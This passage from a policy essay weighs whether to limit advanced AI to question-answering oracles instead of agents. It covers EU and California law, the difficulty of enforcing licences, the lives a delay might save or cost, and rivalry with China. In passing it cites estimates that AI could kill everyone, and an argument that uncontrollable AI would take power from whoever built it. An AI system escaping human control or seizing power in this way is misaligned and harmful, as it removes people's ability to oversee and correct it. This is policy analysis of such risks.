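Programs that an oracle writes and a user runs are harder to classify, because the oracle's answer is only text. Banning them would remove one of an oracle's most valuable uses. If the law allows them, a customer can ask for an agent's code and start it with one click. The law could instead require a person to approve every action, but an employee who approved 1,200 actions in an eight-hour day would have 24 seconds for each.

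The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and leaves the lending decision to the bank. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating this probability is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. An oracle that returns only a number could therefore count as making a decision under this law if its users rely heavily on that number.

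The main laws on advanced AI do not limit it to answering questions. The EU's AI Act uses one definition for systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. Officials may also consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, but the Act does not forbid those tools. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, distinguishes a model giving expert help with weapons from a model carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they manage both risks, but they may still sell agents.

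Customers could also build an agent around a licensed oracle. The licence could forbid this, but the seller would have little incentive to enforce it. A person might ask 20 questions a day, while a program asking one every five seconds would ask 17,280. If the seller charges by the question, one customer who breaks the licence this way brings in as much revenue as 864 who comply. An outside auditor could inspect the seller's records, but the seller would have no records of customers who run their own copies. Keep The Future Human calls for strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, because users can remove the built-in safeguards.

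### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

Critics can point to what people would lose without agents. RAND's simulations suggest that growth would be much lower, and Aguirre accepts as a real drawback that curing diseases would take longer without AI that surpasses people. He replies that people can build such systems later, once someone knows how to make them safe, and that almost everyone would still benefit, the exceptions being those who die in the meantime.

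Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much danger it removes. If a cure would save a million lives a year and agents would deliver it five years sooner, waiting would mean five million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points would still save more lives than it lost on average, even without counting future generations. Basu reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. If waiting removed even a hundredth of that risk, it would be worth it. But if the total risk were one in 100,000, waiting would lose more lives than it saved on this calculation, even if it removed all of the risk.

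Waiting also reduces the danger less if somebody else builds the agents. If American companies sold only oracles, Chinese companies could sell agents to the same customers, and China's armed forces could use them. Basu replies that the United States should seek a global agreement with China but has no reason to rush ahead even without one. He notes that the only wartime use of atomic bombs came when one country had a monopoly, and that restraint followed only after others had the bomb too. This history is a reason to worry less about a rival catching up, but a poor argument for stopping at oracles, since both superpowers built the bomb.

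Aguirre argues that nobody can win a race towards uncontrollable AI, because such systems would take power away from whichever country built them. He would rather the United States funded an "Apollo project" for secure software, controls built into chips and scientific research with AI. If leaders on both sides believed him, each would prefer to stop whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma. His argument is persuasive for a superintelligence that nobody can control, but much weaker for an agent that usually does what its owner wants and gives an army an advantage over an army that has only oracles. A government could therefore accept everything he says about superintelligence and still buy such agents.

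Political demands for a halt have a similar gap. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but such a ban could leave less capable agents legal. Workers also have less reason to support Aguirre's plan than they might expect. He thinks it would greatly reduce the number of jobs agents replace entirely, but that huge displacement over a period of years would still be likely, and he suggests some form of universal basic income or assets.

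Keep The Future Human says that its limits would need less international cooperation than people might think. That claim is more plausible for caps on computing power than for a treaty that allowed only oracles. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't tell from the count whether the chips are running oracles or agents.
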